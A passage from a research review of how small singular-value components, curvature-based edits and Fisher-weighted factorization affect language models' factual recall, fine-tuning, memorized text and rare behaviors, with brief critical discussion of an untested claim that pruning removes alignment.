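Removing the largest tenth caused a large increase for every matrix type. In the up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth, which truncation by singular value would discard first, was worse than removing a tenth from the middle. More generally, according to the published abstract, zeroing the singular values that deviate from the random law raises perplexity far more than zeroing values from the bulk.

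The difference within the MLP matrices is more striking because the smallest tenth holds so little of the energy. In a random matrix of the same shape, it would hold about 3.3%, compared with about 9% for a middle tenth. Removing the smallest tenth therefore did more damage than removing a middle tenth, even though the smallest tenth held perhaps a third as much energy, or less where training had pushed its singular values below the random range.

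Comparisons between matrix types are less reliable because the same cut removes different shares of their energy. The smallest tenth of the singular values holds only about 0.08% of the energy in a random square matrix, but about 40 times that share in an MLP matrix. The weak effect in Pythia's square attention matrices could be partly due to how little energy the cut removes, regardless of what the removed components do.

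Zeroing a component also removes its average contribution. Suppose the inputs to a layer always have a large positive part along vᵢ. The component then adds nearly the same vector to every output, much as a fixed bias would, and later layers come to depend on it. Removing that constant could raise perplexity a lot even if the component carried no information about the particular text. This could be happening here because F includes the mean, so one of its leading eigenvectors may be the average activation. Xu avoided the problem at the unembedding by replacing the removed part with its average over separate calibration texts. Each text then kept the constant and lost only its deviation from the average, so a missing constant can't explain the rise in loss there. We don't have a comparable result for the MLPs in Pythia, so we don't know how much of the effect there would survive this correction.

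### How a small singular value can matter

The published paper proposes a linear random-matrix model to explain how vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones. A draft by Staats and colleagues explains the idea informally. Many singular values of a square matrix start near zero, so training has its effect mostly by strengthening a few of those directions. In a non-square matrix, every singular value starts well above zero, and training can also change a direction's relative weight by shrinking its singular value.

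The following calculation isn't their model, but it illustrates the idea with a standard result on covariance matrices. Take a random matrix W whose output dimension is 1/c times its input dimension, and scale it so that it amplifies an average input direction by 1. Suppose training reduces its response along one input direction f to a fraction a of what it was. If a² < 1 − √c, a singular value separates from the bottom of the bulk, at

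σ = a √(1 − c/(1 − a²)),

and the squared overlap between its input direction and f is

[1 − c/(1 − a²)²] / [1 − c/(1 − a²)].

For the shape of BERT's up matrix, c is 1/4 and the bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Halving the response along f produces a singular value of 0.41, whose input direction has a squared overlap of 0.83 with f. This would look just like the measurements, which show an outlier below the bulk, aligned with a direction in the data. In a square matrix, c is 1 and the condition fails for every a above zero. The bulk already contains values near zero, so only near-total suppression would single out a direction.

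Suppose that inputs along f are ten times as large as inputs along other directions. The new smallest component responds to about 9.1 of those 10 units and contributes 0.41 × 9.1, or about 3.7, to the output. A typical component with a singular value near 1 and an input of size 1 contributes about 1. Removing the component with the smallest singular value therefore does more damage than removing a typical one.

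In this example, training weakened a strong, common input, and the rest of the network came to depend on the reduced level. The same mechanism could work for a rare input, as in the earlier example with two components, but it would no longer show up in the average activations. The explanation is also harder to apply to Llama, whose query matrices are square but still showed small-end overlap in block 5. For the explanation to hold there, training would have had to suppress some directions almost completely.

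### Before and after fine-tuning

The experiment most relevant to alignment used BERT and BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. The team removed one tenth of the spectrum from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning the model on BoolQ.

Removing the largest tenth, either before or after fine-tuning, left the model close to guessing. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the error bars of five random seeds, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. According to the published abstract, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

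The drafts use this to reconcile two earlier findings. In 2022, Hsu and colleagues truncated a BERT model already fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity. Xu reports that in their experiment, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt as much as removing the second-largest tenth. Later work found that removing small components could improve a model that had received no extra fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues concluded that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. Their own perplexity test doesn't fit this well, because Pythia had only been pretrained and the smallest tenth of the singular values in its MLP matrices still mattered.

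A larger problem is that the two conditions differ in more than the location of the new knowledge. Fine-tuning after the cut can repair the damage, because it updates every weight and so can refill the emptied components or train other components to replace them. It also fits the answer layer to the activations that the damaged model produces. If the cut comes last, the answer layer and all the later blocks receive activations that they were never trained on.

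The BoolQ result would therefore be the same if pretraining had put useful features in the smallest tenth and fine-tuning had only learned to use them. The comparison does show that those features were easy to replace, since fine-tuning could not make up for the loss of the largest tenth. In practice, truncating a fine-tuned model without further training may lose accuracy that retraining would have kept.

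Under the previous section's random model, the rule for weak additions implies that a weight change unrelated to the existing directions would lose only about 0.08% of its effect in a square matrix, and 3.3% in an MLP matrix, when the smallest tenth of the spectrum is removed. These figures are rough because BERT's trained matrices aren't random, but they make it unlikely that the cut hurt BoolQ accuracy by removing a weight change spread evenly over the spectrum. Either fine-tuning concentrated its changes at the small end, or the cut damaged older features that the fine-tuned model needed.

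An experiment could separate these explanations by undoing fine-tuning's changes in the smallest tenth of the spectrum instead of deleting that tenth. One could subtract only the part of the weight change ΔW that lies in the pretrained matrix's input and output singular directions for that tenth. The pretrained features would stay in place, so if accuracy still fell, fine-tuning must have added something useful there. Using the whole tenth rather than single directions would also avoid the problem that neighboring directions mix during training.

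### Later evidence on where fine-tuning writes

The closest follow-up is a small student project, *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*. It removed singular values from versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on several language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The smallest values mattered for complex tasks early in fine-tuning, but less so with longer training. The small values that mattered were mostly in the MLPs of early layers, which fits the BERT measurements. If the same happens in other models, the effect on BoolQ may depend on when fine-tuning stops, and the drafts' general statement that fine-tuning relies on small values would be too broad.

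Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, give stronger evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes its changes at the small end of the spectrum. They fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA3-8B on a mixture of commonsense tasks that includes BoolQ's training questions. In the layers they sampled, the largest singular values grew and the rest hardly changed. The leading singular vectors became nearly perpendicular to the vectors at the same ranks before fine-tuning, while the lower ones stayed closely aligned with theirs.

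The low similarity at the top may exaggerate how far those directions turned, because two components that merely swap ranks also give a similarity near zero. The stability lower down is more reliable evidence. Directions with closely spaced singular values turn most easily, so if they stayed aligned, the weight change there must have been very small. But Si and colleagues did not remove any components to test the effect on accuracy, and a small change can still have a large effect if the inputs along it are large.

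Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, disagree with both groups about singular values. They fully fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning tasks, including a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Singular values changed by at most about 0.005, and the changes were not concentrated at either end of the spectrum. This hardly contradicts the BoolQ experiment, which measured the effect of removing components rather than changes in their singular values, although Jin and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, including that of Staats and colleagues.

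Their other test is more informative because it restored old singular vectors instead of deleting components. In the LLaMA model, restoring the top 2,560 of 4,096 vectors from an earlier checkpoint substantially reduced performance on the trained version of the game. They conclude that the task knowledge is mainly in the leading vectors, although 2,560 is well over half of the spectrum. Restoring the last 1,024 vectors brought back some of the model's ability to play under changed rules, which it had lost during fine-tuning. Qwen's performance barely changed. So in one model, fine-tuning had a meaningful effect at the small end of the spectrum, but that effect hurt generalization. The earlier checkpoint had already received some fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show what the earliest steps changed.

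Truncating ΔW in *Shortcuts in the Tail* reduced the task accuracy of three instruction-tuned models by less than two percentage points. This doesn't contradict the BoolQ result, because the two results concern different spectra.

### From BoolQ to alignment

Staats and colleagues drew a safety warning from this experiment in their drafts, writing in one that "pruning an already aligned model risks eliminating the alignment." They reasoned that alignment is a form of fine-tuning and that fine-tuning relies on small singular values, so truncating those values would remove the alignment. They also suggested that alignment can reduce performance on reasoning tasks, which might explain why removing small components sometimes improves scores.

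The May 2025 abstract in the code release for *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) no longer mentions alignment, and neither does the published abstract. Both say only that the smallest tenth of singular values *can* be the third most influential after fine-tuning, a claim the BoolQ experiment supports. However, *SMoA* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method, still uses the stronger wording. It cites the study as evidence that removing small components makes models worse at predicting text, and that the effect is larger after alignment or fine-tuning.

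The team never truncated an aligned model, and their perplexity tests did not measure refusals. The fine-tuned BERT model's only purpose was to answer BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about passages, so a fall in accuracy was a fall in its main ability. The safety hypothesis instead predicts a selective loss of refusals, and testing it would require measuring both refusals and general ability in the same chat model before and after truncation.

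Xu's experiments at the unembedding are slightly more relevant because they include instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In both, changes along the directions with the smallest singular values disproportionately affected the next-token prediction. Xu found the same pattern in the base models, so instruction tuning wasn't needed to make these directions important. The test texts were ordinary web pages without chat formatting, which would rarely give a model a reason to refuse.

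## Factual recall that improves when small components are removed

Most of the experiments so far found that removing small components does damage. But in *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that a language model answered almost twice as many factual questions correctly after they removed about 99% of the components of one matrix. The gains came mostly on rare facts, though the hypothesis predicts that truncation should remove those first. Staats and colleagues had results like this in mind when they suggested that small components matter mainly after fine-tuning.

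### Truncating a single matrix

The method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), truncates one weight matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, with no further training. It requires choosing a type of matrix, a layer, and the fraction ρ of components to keep. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations on 20% of a dataset, then tested the most accurate one on the other 80%. Most of their searches covered both MLP matrices in every layer and seven values of ρ from 0.9 down to 0.01, or 392 candidates for a model with 28 layers.

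The main test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 with public training data, and CounterFact, a set of about 20,000 facts with three wordings each, such as that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French. An answer counts as correct only if it is the model's most probable next token. The best truncation of a single matrix kept about 40 of 4,096 components (ρ = 0.01) in the up matrix of the last layer and raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%. The average log loss on the right answer fell from 5.78 to 5.05, so its typical probability rose from about 0.3% to 0.6%.

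This gain probably wasn't due to chance, since the search chose only three settings using about 13,000 examples. When the model got a question right after a mild reduction, it also got it right after larger ones, until accuracy dipped at a reduction of 99.95%, which leaves about two components. A greedy search over several layers raised accuracy further, to 29.2%.

Truncation made ordinary prediction slightly worse. Truncating an up matrix raised perplexity on the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, from 4.8 to 5.0, and truncating a down matrix raised it to 4.9.

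Removing a large share of the components from the attention matrices had little effect on recall. In the MLPs, the effect depended heavily on the layer, with truncation hurting recall in the early layers and beginning to help at around layer 20.

### Which facts came back, and what had hidden them

For each question, the team counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Accuracy rose most for facts with few such documents. Common facts had less room to improve because the model already knew more of them, but if the method had erased rare knowledge, accuracy on the rare facts would have fallen.

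Before truncation, the model often answered these questions with "the", "of" or another very common word. The team then did the reverse of LASER and kept only the small components of the matrix. On questions where LASER had corrected the model's answer, the model gave a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language in place of French.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the large and small components push the output toward conflicting answers, which combine into a generic one. For example, suppose the large components add 3 to the score for "French" and 2 to the score for "the", while the small ones add 3 to "German" and 2 to "the". Either set alone would make a language the top answer, but together they give "the" a score of 4 and each language 3. In the real model the two contributions don't simply add, because the best cut was in the up matrix and a nonlinear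 function follows it.

Two of the team's other tests suggest that part of the gain comes from weakening a late MLP, whatever the method. Removing the whole layer could also beat the original model, and so could zeroing the individual weights with the smallest absolute values in late MLP layers. Removing the layer did worse than truncation, however, so the large components that truncation keeps do add something.

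### Word associations that compete with context

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, propose a reason why a late MLP would favor "the". They distinguish associations that depend only on the last word, such as "in" followed by "the", from predictions that combine several words of the context. They put factual recall in the second group because the model needs "Madrid" to complete "Madrid is located in" with "Spain". In their account, MLPs tend to learn the simple associations and attention learns to use the context. Truncating an MLP weakens the simple associations, so the prediction based on context becomes the most likely one.

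Chen and colleagues tested this on a small artificial task. Each sequence contains a trigger token several times. Half the time, the next token is the sequence's correct one, which the model has to infer from context. Otherwise it is a "noise" token, which is the same in every sequence and stands in for "the". A two-layer transformer trained on these sequences predicted noise about half the time, as it should. When they removed its second MLP, the model predicted the correct token with a probability of about 0.98. Its second attention layer had learned to attend only to earlier correct tokens.

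A theorem about a simplified model explains why the MLP learns the noise first. Let α be the probability of noise, N the number of ordinary tokens and η the learning rate. After one training step from zero weights, the MLP contributes a margin of about ηα toward the noise token, while attention contributes only about ηα/N. The last token is always the trigger, so every noisy example strengthens the same association in the MLP. Attention initially averages over the whole context, which dilutes the signal. With the 65 ordinary tokens used in the experiment, attention's margin would be about 65 times smaller than the MLP's.

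This part of the account concerns layers and does not put the noise in small components. The link to singular values comes from another theorem, for a model with no MLP in which one matrix has to store everything. With two possible inputs, the full matrix keeps predicting noise at the training rate, but its rank-one truncation eventually predicts only the correct token. A simple case shows why. Suppose noise and the correct answer are equally likely, and write the scores for token 1, token 2 and noise in that order:

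Input 1: (2, −4, 2) = (3, −3, 0) + (−1, −1, 2)

Input 2: (−4, 2, 2) = (−3, 3, 0) + (−1, −1, 2)

The component of the weight matrix that distinguishes the inputs has a singular value of 6, and the component common to them, which favors noise, has a singular value of about 3.5. Truncating the matrix to rank one removes the common component and raises the probability of the correct token from 50% to 95%.

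Chen and colleagues write that the result extends easily to more inputs, but the order of the components may not. With four inputs, perpendicular embeddings and training from zero, the scores for one input would look like (6, −4, −4, −4, 6). The shared part would then have a singular value of about 13.4 and the others 10 each, so truncation would keep the noise. The theorem shows that a generic answer can end up in the smallest component, but not that it usually does. When the team trained the two-layer transformer without MLPs, truncating a first-layer attention matrix to 5% of its rank helped only a little, and going to 1% destroyed performance.

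### The same competition in Pythia

Chen and colleagues studied real language models using snapshots of Pythia saved during training. The models learned to predict "the" after a preposition within about 10 training steps, but took about 2,000 to start completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a snapshot of Pythia-1B, LASER raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 on 100 such sentences.

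Truncating the last layer's up matrix lowered the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 50% to 3% and raised that of "Spain" from 8% to 30%. Banning "the" and "a" from the full model's answers would raise "Spain" only to about 18%, so truncation must also have changed the scores of the remaining words.

In this example, the full model continues "the" with "the north of Spain", so its prediction is not really wrong. It also predicts "Spain" immediately if the prompt ends with "in the country of". CounterFact's scoring counts a fact as unknown when the model puts other words before the answer, so the full model may already have been able to produce some of the facts that LASER "recovered" if given a different prompt. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), training encourages this kind of prediction because, for a rare fact, a model can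 often achieve a lower loss by predicting a common continuation than by naming the right entity.

This would also explain why GPT-J's perplexity rose while its factual accuracy improved, because "the" is often the right prediction in ordinary text. Xu's results at the unembedding suggest that small components can affect which of the leading candidates ranks first, so whether removing them helps depends on which candidate is correct on the test.

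### What this means for rare behaviors

In the weight matrix from GPT-J's last MLP, the large components were enough to produce the rare facts, and the small ones masked them with common words or competing answers. Earlier layers may have supplied much of the knowledge, because the model could improve even without that layer.

This result is a counterexample to the idea that rare behaviors must sit in small components. A small component can also suppress a rare behavior, a possibility the hypothesis leaves out, so removing that component could make the behavior more common. *Shortcuts in the Tail* reports a similar effect in the spectrum of the weight change, where truncation weakened the unwanted competing behavior. Whether truncation weakens or strengthens a behavior therefore depends partly on what competes with it, and measuring how often the behavior occurs can't show whether the knowledge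 is lost or another response is overriding it.

### How general the improvement is

Sharma and colleagues ran LASER on eight tasks with three models. The table shows the results for GPT-J. Its CounterFact figures differ slightly from those above.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Layer of the up matrix (of 28) | Components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1% | 24.0% | 28 | 1% |
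| Wikidata questions | 51.8% | 65.9% | 28 | 1% |
| HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 28 | 10% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 25 | 1% |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 15 | 1% |
| Profession from a biography | 75.6% | 82.1% | 19 | 1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.9% | 55.6% | 8 | 80% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% | 38.3% | 27 | 1% |

The best layer changes with the task, so LASER did not find one set of noisy components that users could discard for every task. The gain on CounterFact was also much smaller in the other models, from 35.6% to 37.6% in Llama 2 7B and from 17.3% to 19.3% in RoBERTa. RoBERTa's best cut on that task kept 80% of the components.

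Some of the gains on tasks with two possible answers may have little to do with knowledge. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version of LASER that picks matrices using the gradients of their singular values on 100 examples. It raised GPT-J's accuracy on epistemic reasoning from 37.1% to as much as 62.9%. The two accuracies add up to 100%, and RoBERTa also started at 37.1%, as would happen if both models gave every question the same label and truncation switched GPT-J to the other label. CounterFact is less prone to this problem because its answers are open-ended.

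Sreeram and colleagues attribute the gains largely to the format of the prompts, which is why 100 examples are enough. Chen and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, are consistent with this explanation. They truncated one late MLP matrix in somewhat newer models and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | One example: before → after | Eight examples: before → after |
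|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

Truncation helped when the prompt gave little guidance and hurt in the standard test with eight examples. The extra examples may already steer the model away from generic continuations, as truncation does, in which case truncation would only do harm.

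### Later work on newer models

Direct follow-ups to LASER have used old models. Sreeram and colleagues tested only GPT-J and RoBERTa, and *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to three-dimensional arrays of weights, also uses GPT-J's matrices. The choice of layer may not carry over to newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLP layers impairs factual recall most in GPT-type models and Llama-3.1-8B, whereas early attention layers are central in most Qwen models. This is consistent with the harm LASER did in GPT-J's early MLPs, but it gives no reason to expect LASER's effects to vary by layer in the same way in Qwen.

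The broader idea that removing weights can improve a model does hold for newer models. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, trained a mask that sets some weights of the MLP gate matrices to zero, and changed nothing else. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deleting fewer than 0.05% of all weights raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3% to 83.6%, about as high as with full fine-tuning. The method also matched full fine-tuning in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But training selected individual weights for the task, without regard to singular values, so the result doesn't suggest that small components are noise.

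Truncating every matrix, as compression does, makes factual recall worse. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) reports a test in which every layer of Llama-3-8B was compressed to 90% of its original parameters. For a square matrix, this requires dropping more than half of the components. Accuracy on NQOpen, a set of open factual questions, fell from 29.0% to 3.1%, while accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 79.7% to 70.1%.

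The contrast is partly an artifact, since guessing gives 50% on PIQA and almost nothing on NQOpen. But PIQA lost about a third of its above-chance score and NQOpen lost nearly 90%, so factual accuracy still fell far more. This doesn't show that small components store the facts, because Wang and Bagci found that facts with rare answers tend to be lost first under many kinds of damage. Learning a separate rank for each matrix, at the same total size, brought NQOpen back to 19.6%, so much of the loss came from how the ranks were divided among the matrices.

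## Memorized text and ranking directions by their effect on the loss

Reciting training text word for word is a clearer example of a rare behavior than recalling a fact. A country's capital comes up in many sentences, but the exact continuation of a paragraph helps a model only when that paragraph appears. If small components hold whatever a model seldom needs, they should hold memorized passages. Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for such passages using two rankings of weight directions, one by singular value and one by how strongly a change to the weights affects the loss. The second ranking separated memorized text from ordinary text more cleanly.

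### Curvature and K-FAC

Suppose we change a weight matrix by a small amount t along some direction, where a direction is now itself a matrix of the same shape. The average loss changes by about

slope × t + ½ × curvature × t².

After training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the curvature determines how much a change to the weights raises the loss. It barely changes along flat directions but rises quickly along sharply curved ones.

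A full table of curvatures for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC uses only the activation covariance A and the gradient covariance G, and estimates the curvature along uᵢvⱼᵀ as the product of G's eigenvalue λᵢ and A's eigenvalue μⱼ. This treats activations and gradients as independent, so the estimate can be high even if the gradient along uᵢ and the activation along vⱼ are never large on the same token. Merullo and colleagues estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens of the kind of text their model was trained on.

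They then rewrote each matrix in these directions:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Every uᵢ pairs with every vⱼ, so a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million components instead of 4,096. The edit keeps enough of the pairs with the largest λᵢμⱼ to account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the other Cᵢⱼ to zero. The edited matrix generally keeps its full rank, so the edit doesn't save space the way truncation does.

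The ranking uses only curvature and leaves out Cᵢⱼ, the amount of each component in the matrix. Under the same approximation, removing a component raises the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², so removing a flat component with a large coefficient can raise the loss more than removing a sharp one with a tiny coefficient. Truncation by singular value, by contrast, uses the size of each component but not the loss.

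### Why a memorized passage looks flat

Merullo and colleagues remove directions in which the loss, averaged over many examples, is flat. This is compatible with earlier studies, which found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved because a slight change to the relevant weights stops the model from reproducing it.

Ranking directions by their average curvature reflects both how sensitive a behavior is and how often it occurs. Suppose each of 10,000 passages depends on a private direction, with curvature 100 for that passage and zero for the others, and all of them depend on a shared direction with curvature 1. Averaged over the dataset, each private direction has a curvature of 100/10,000, or 0.01, which makes it 100 times flatter than the shared direction even though it is 100 times sharper for its own passage. If 100 of the passages were copies of the same text, that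 text's direction would have an average curvature of 1, the same as the shared direction.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested this account on models small enough to compute each layer's Fisher information exactly. Fisher information, which K-FAC approximates, measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in its weights. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the training data of an image classifier. When they kept only about 45 of the sharpest directions in the first layer, the classifier had nearly full accuracy on real images but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff could remove the memorized noise while preserving accuracy on real images.

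The results also depended on the data used to compute the curvature. When the team instead gave 10% of the real images wrong labels, one late layer separated the memorized labels well if they computed the curvature from correctly labeled images only, but less well if they included the mislabeled images. A rare behavior therefore has no fixed place in this ranking either. For example, computing the curvature on harmful requests would probably move the directions used for refusal up the ranking.

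### What the edit did to a language model

Merullo and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text did. Singular vectors showed no such consistent order. In the last layer, memorized text activated the top tenth of singular vectors 26% more strongly than ordinary text did, contrary to the conjecture that recitation depends on small components.

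The edit kept 60% of the total curvature in the gate and up matrices of layers 23 to 25. The tests used training passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens, and historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could complete. The table also shows SVD truncation and BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses examples of the text to be forgotten to learn which weights to delete.

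| | Unedited | K-FAC edit | SVD truncation | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

Plain truncation did about as well as the K-FAC edit here. This may support the idea that small singular components hold memorized text, depending on what the paper means by "pruning ratios". It gives the best SVD settings as ratios of 0.5% for the up and down matrices and 50% for the gate matrix in layer 21. If these are the shares removed, cutting fairly few small components had a surprisingly large effect. If they are the shares kept, as the 5% figure for the team's image models is, the edit nearly erased two of that layer's three MLP matrices, and the result is weak evidence about small components in particular.

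The team also reports no comparison with random damage that raises perplexity equally, and exact recitation is easy to break. A model that got each token right 93% of the time, independently, would recite a 48-token passage only about 3% of the time. The edited model's continuations differed widely from the originals, but a single wrong token can change everything after it. Some of the memorized text also remained accessible. When the team shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

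The effects on other tasks are better evidence that the K-FAC edit is selective:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| GSM8K, school math problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
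| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

On TriviaQA, the model lost 4 percentage points in the version where it could read the answer in a source text and 13 in the version where it had to remember the answer. General damage to reading or answering questions would not explain that difference. The team reports such benchmarks for the K-FAC edit and BalancedSubnet but not for SVD truncation, so we don't know whether truncation would also spare reasoning.

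Accuracy fell more on rarer facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the unedited model on naming companies' chief executives, but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. In GPT-J, by contrast, removing part of one late MLP matrix helped the model recall infrequent facts. The frequency order is approximate because the team took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

Arithmetic is harder to explain. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorized many individual sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Either way, weight directions with low average curvature seem to have narrow uses, some of which are valuable.

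Removing flat directions can also reveal a general ability that memorization was masking. In an image model trained with 10% random labels, the K-FAC edit reduced recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the model then gave the true label for 66.5% of the affected images, up from 10.5%. SVD truncation reduced recall by the same amount but recovered the true label for only 58.9%. Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect in small transformers that infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Keeping only the sharpest directions of a middle MLP recovered about half of the ability on new rules that the models had lost to overfitting, while the same edit to the attention layer only made performance worse.

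Memorization doesn't seem to be concentrated in the same layers of every model. Merullo and colleagues got their best language-model results from late layers, whereas *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that the lower layers of Pythia models were the most involved in memorizing and forgetting. The methods could explain some of this difference, since the layer that is easiest to edit isn't necessarily the one where most of the learning happened.

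### Fisher-weighted factorization

Sensitivity to the loss had already served as a guide for compression. Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, estimated the Fisher information of each weight as its average squared gradient on a task's training data. They wanted the low-rank matrix W̃ that minimizes

Σᵢⱼ Iᵢⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − W̃ᵢⱼ)²,

where Iᵢⱼ is the Fisher information of weight Wᵢⱼ. This generally has no direct solution, so they gave every weight in a row the same importance, the row's total. One can then multiply each row by the square root of its importance, compute an ordinary SVD, truncate it and divide the rows by the same factors. An error in a sensitive row now costs more than an equal error elsewhere.

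They were motivated by an experiment in which they removed one tenth of the spectrum at a time from every layer of a BERT model for sentence similarity. They then repeated the experiment with the weighted components. Staats and colleagues later built on the first experiment.

| Tenth removed | 1st (largest) | 2nd | 5th | 9th | 10th (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of performance, plain SVD | 25.4% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
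| Loss of performance, weighted SVD | 24.1% | 6.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With plain SVD, the harm declines steadily through the ninth tenth, but the last tenth does about 50 times as much damage as the ninth despite having smaller singular values. Weighting removes this jump. The smallest components of the plain SVD evidently contained something necessary for the task, and scaling up the sensitive rows moved it higher in the ranking.

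It is less clear what that was. The gradient for a weight is its input activation multiplied by the gradient at its output. In the layout that Hsu and colleagues use, each row belongs to one input coordinate, so a row can score highly because that input is always large. The smallest tenth may therefore have supplied a nearly constant contribution that later layers depended on. The same possibility complicates the results from Pythia. These figures also describe the model's main task, not a rare behavior.

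Weighting made a large difference before any retraining. With a third of the components kept, the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell from 84.1 to 42.9 with plain SVD and to 59.4 with weighting. Further fine-tuning raised the scores to 80.1 and 82.2, respectively. But the method protects only the weights that matter for the data it uses. If that data contains no harmful requests, the weights involved in refusing them get no extra protection unless they also matter for ordinary text.

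*Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (2022) drops the shared row weights and minimizes the original sum numerically. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) brings a Kronecker-factored approximation, the family that K-FAC belongs to, into the compression of large language models. With K-FAC's two matrices, the predicted increase in loss is

½ ‖G^½ (W̃ − W) A^½‖².

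Truncating the SVD of G^½WA^½ and then undoing the scaling gives the best rank-k W̃. This method ranks components by both their size and the curvature along them, whereas plain truncation uses only size and the K-FAC edit uses only curvature.

### More mechanisms than perpendicular directions

All these methods build their components from perpendicular directions, although with Fisher weighting the directions are perpendicular only in the rescaled matrix. A space with d dimensions can have at most d perpendicular directions. Models may have more mechanisms than that, which is possible if the directions overlap. This is called superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that SVD can't identify mechanisms in superposition, and that SVD treats each layer separately although a mechanism may span several.

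Suppose a matrix has three mechanisms that each read from a different direction in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, and write to three perpendicular outputs. If all three have strength 1, the matrix has two singular values, both about 1.22, and neither component corresponds to a single mechanism. Removing the input direction that the first mechanism reads from eliminates that mechanism's response and a quarter of the response of each of the other two. Removing any other direction in the plane would also affect more than one mechanism. If refusal overlaps with other behaviors like this, it has no position of its own in the spectrum, however the perpendicular directions are ranked.

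### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), learns rank-one pieces that add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. The pieces can overlap, and a matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns.

During training, a second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token. The method then weakens or removes the pieces rated unnecessary, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination an optimizer finds most harmful, and penalizes any change in the model's output. Further penalties favor using few pieces per token and making each piece useful on few inputs. Each piece therefore has a separate importance for each token instead of one rank for the whole dataset, so the method should suit rare behaviors.

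The team decomposed 24 matrices in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 remained in use, and about 205 were needed for an average token. An SVD of the same matrices would have 18,432 components. Only 15 pieces were needed for the query matrix in the second layer, although it has 768 singular values.

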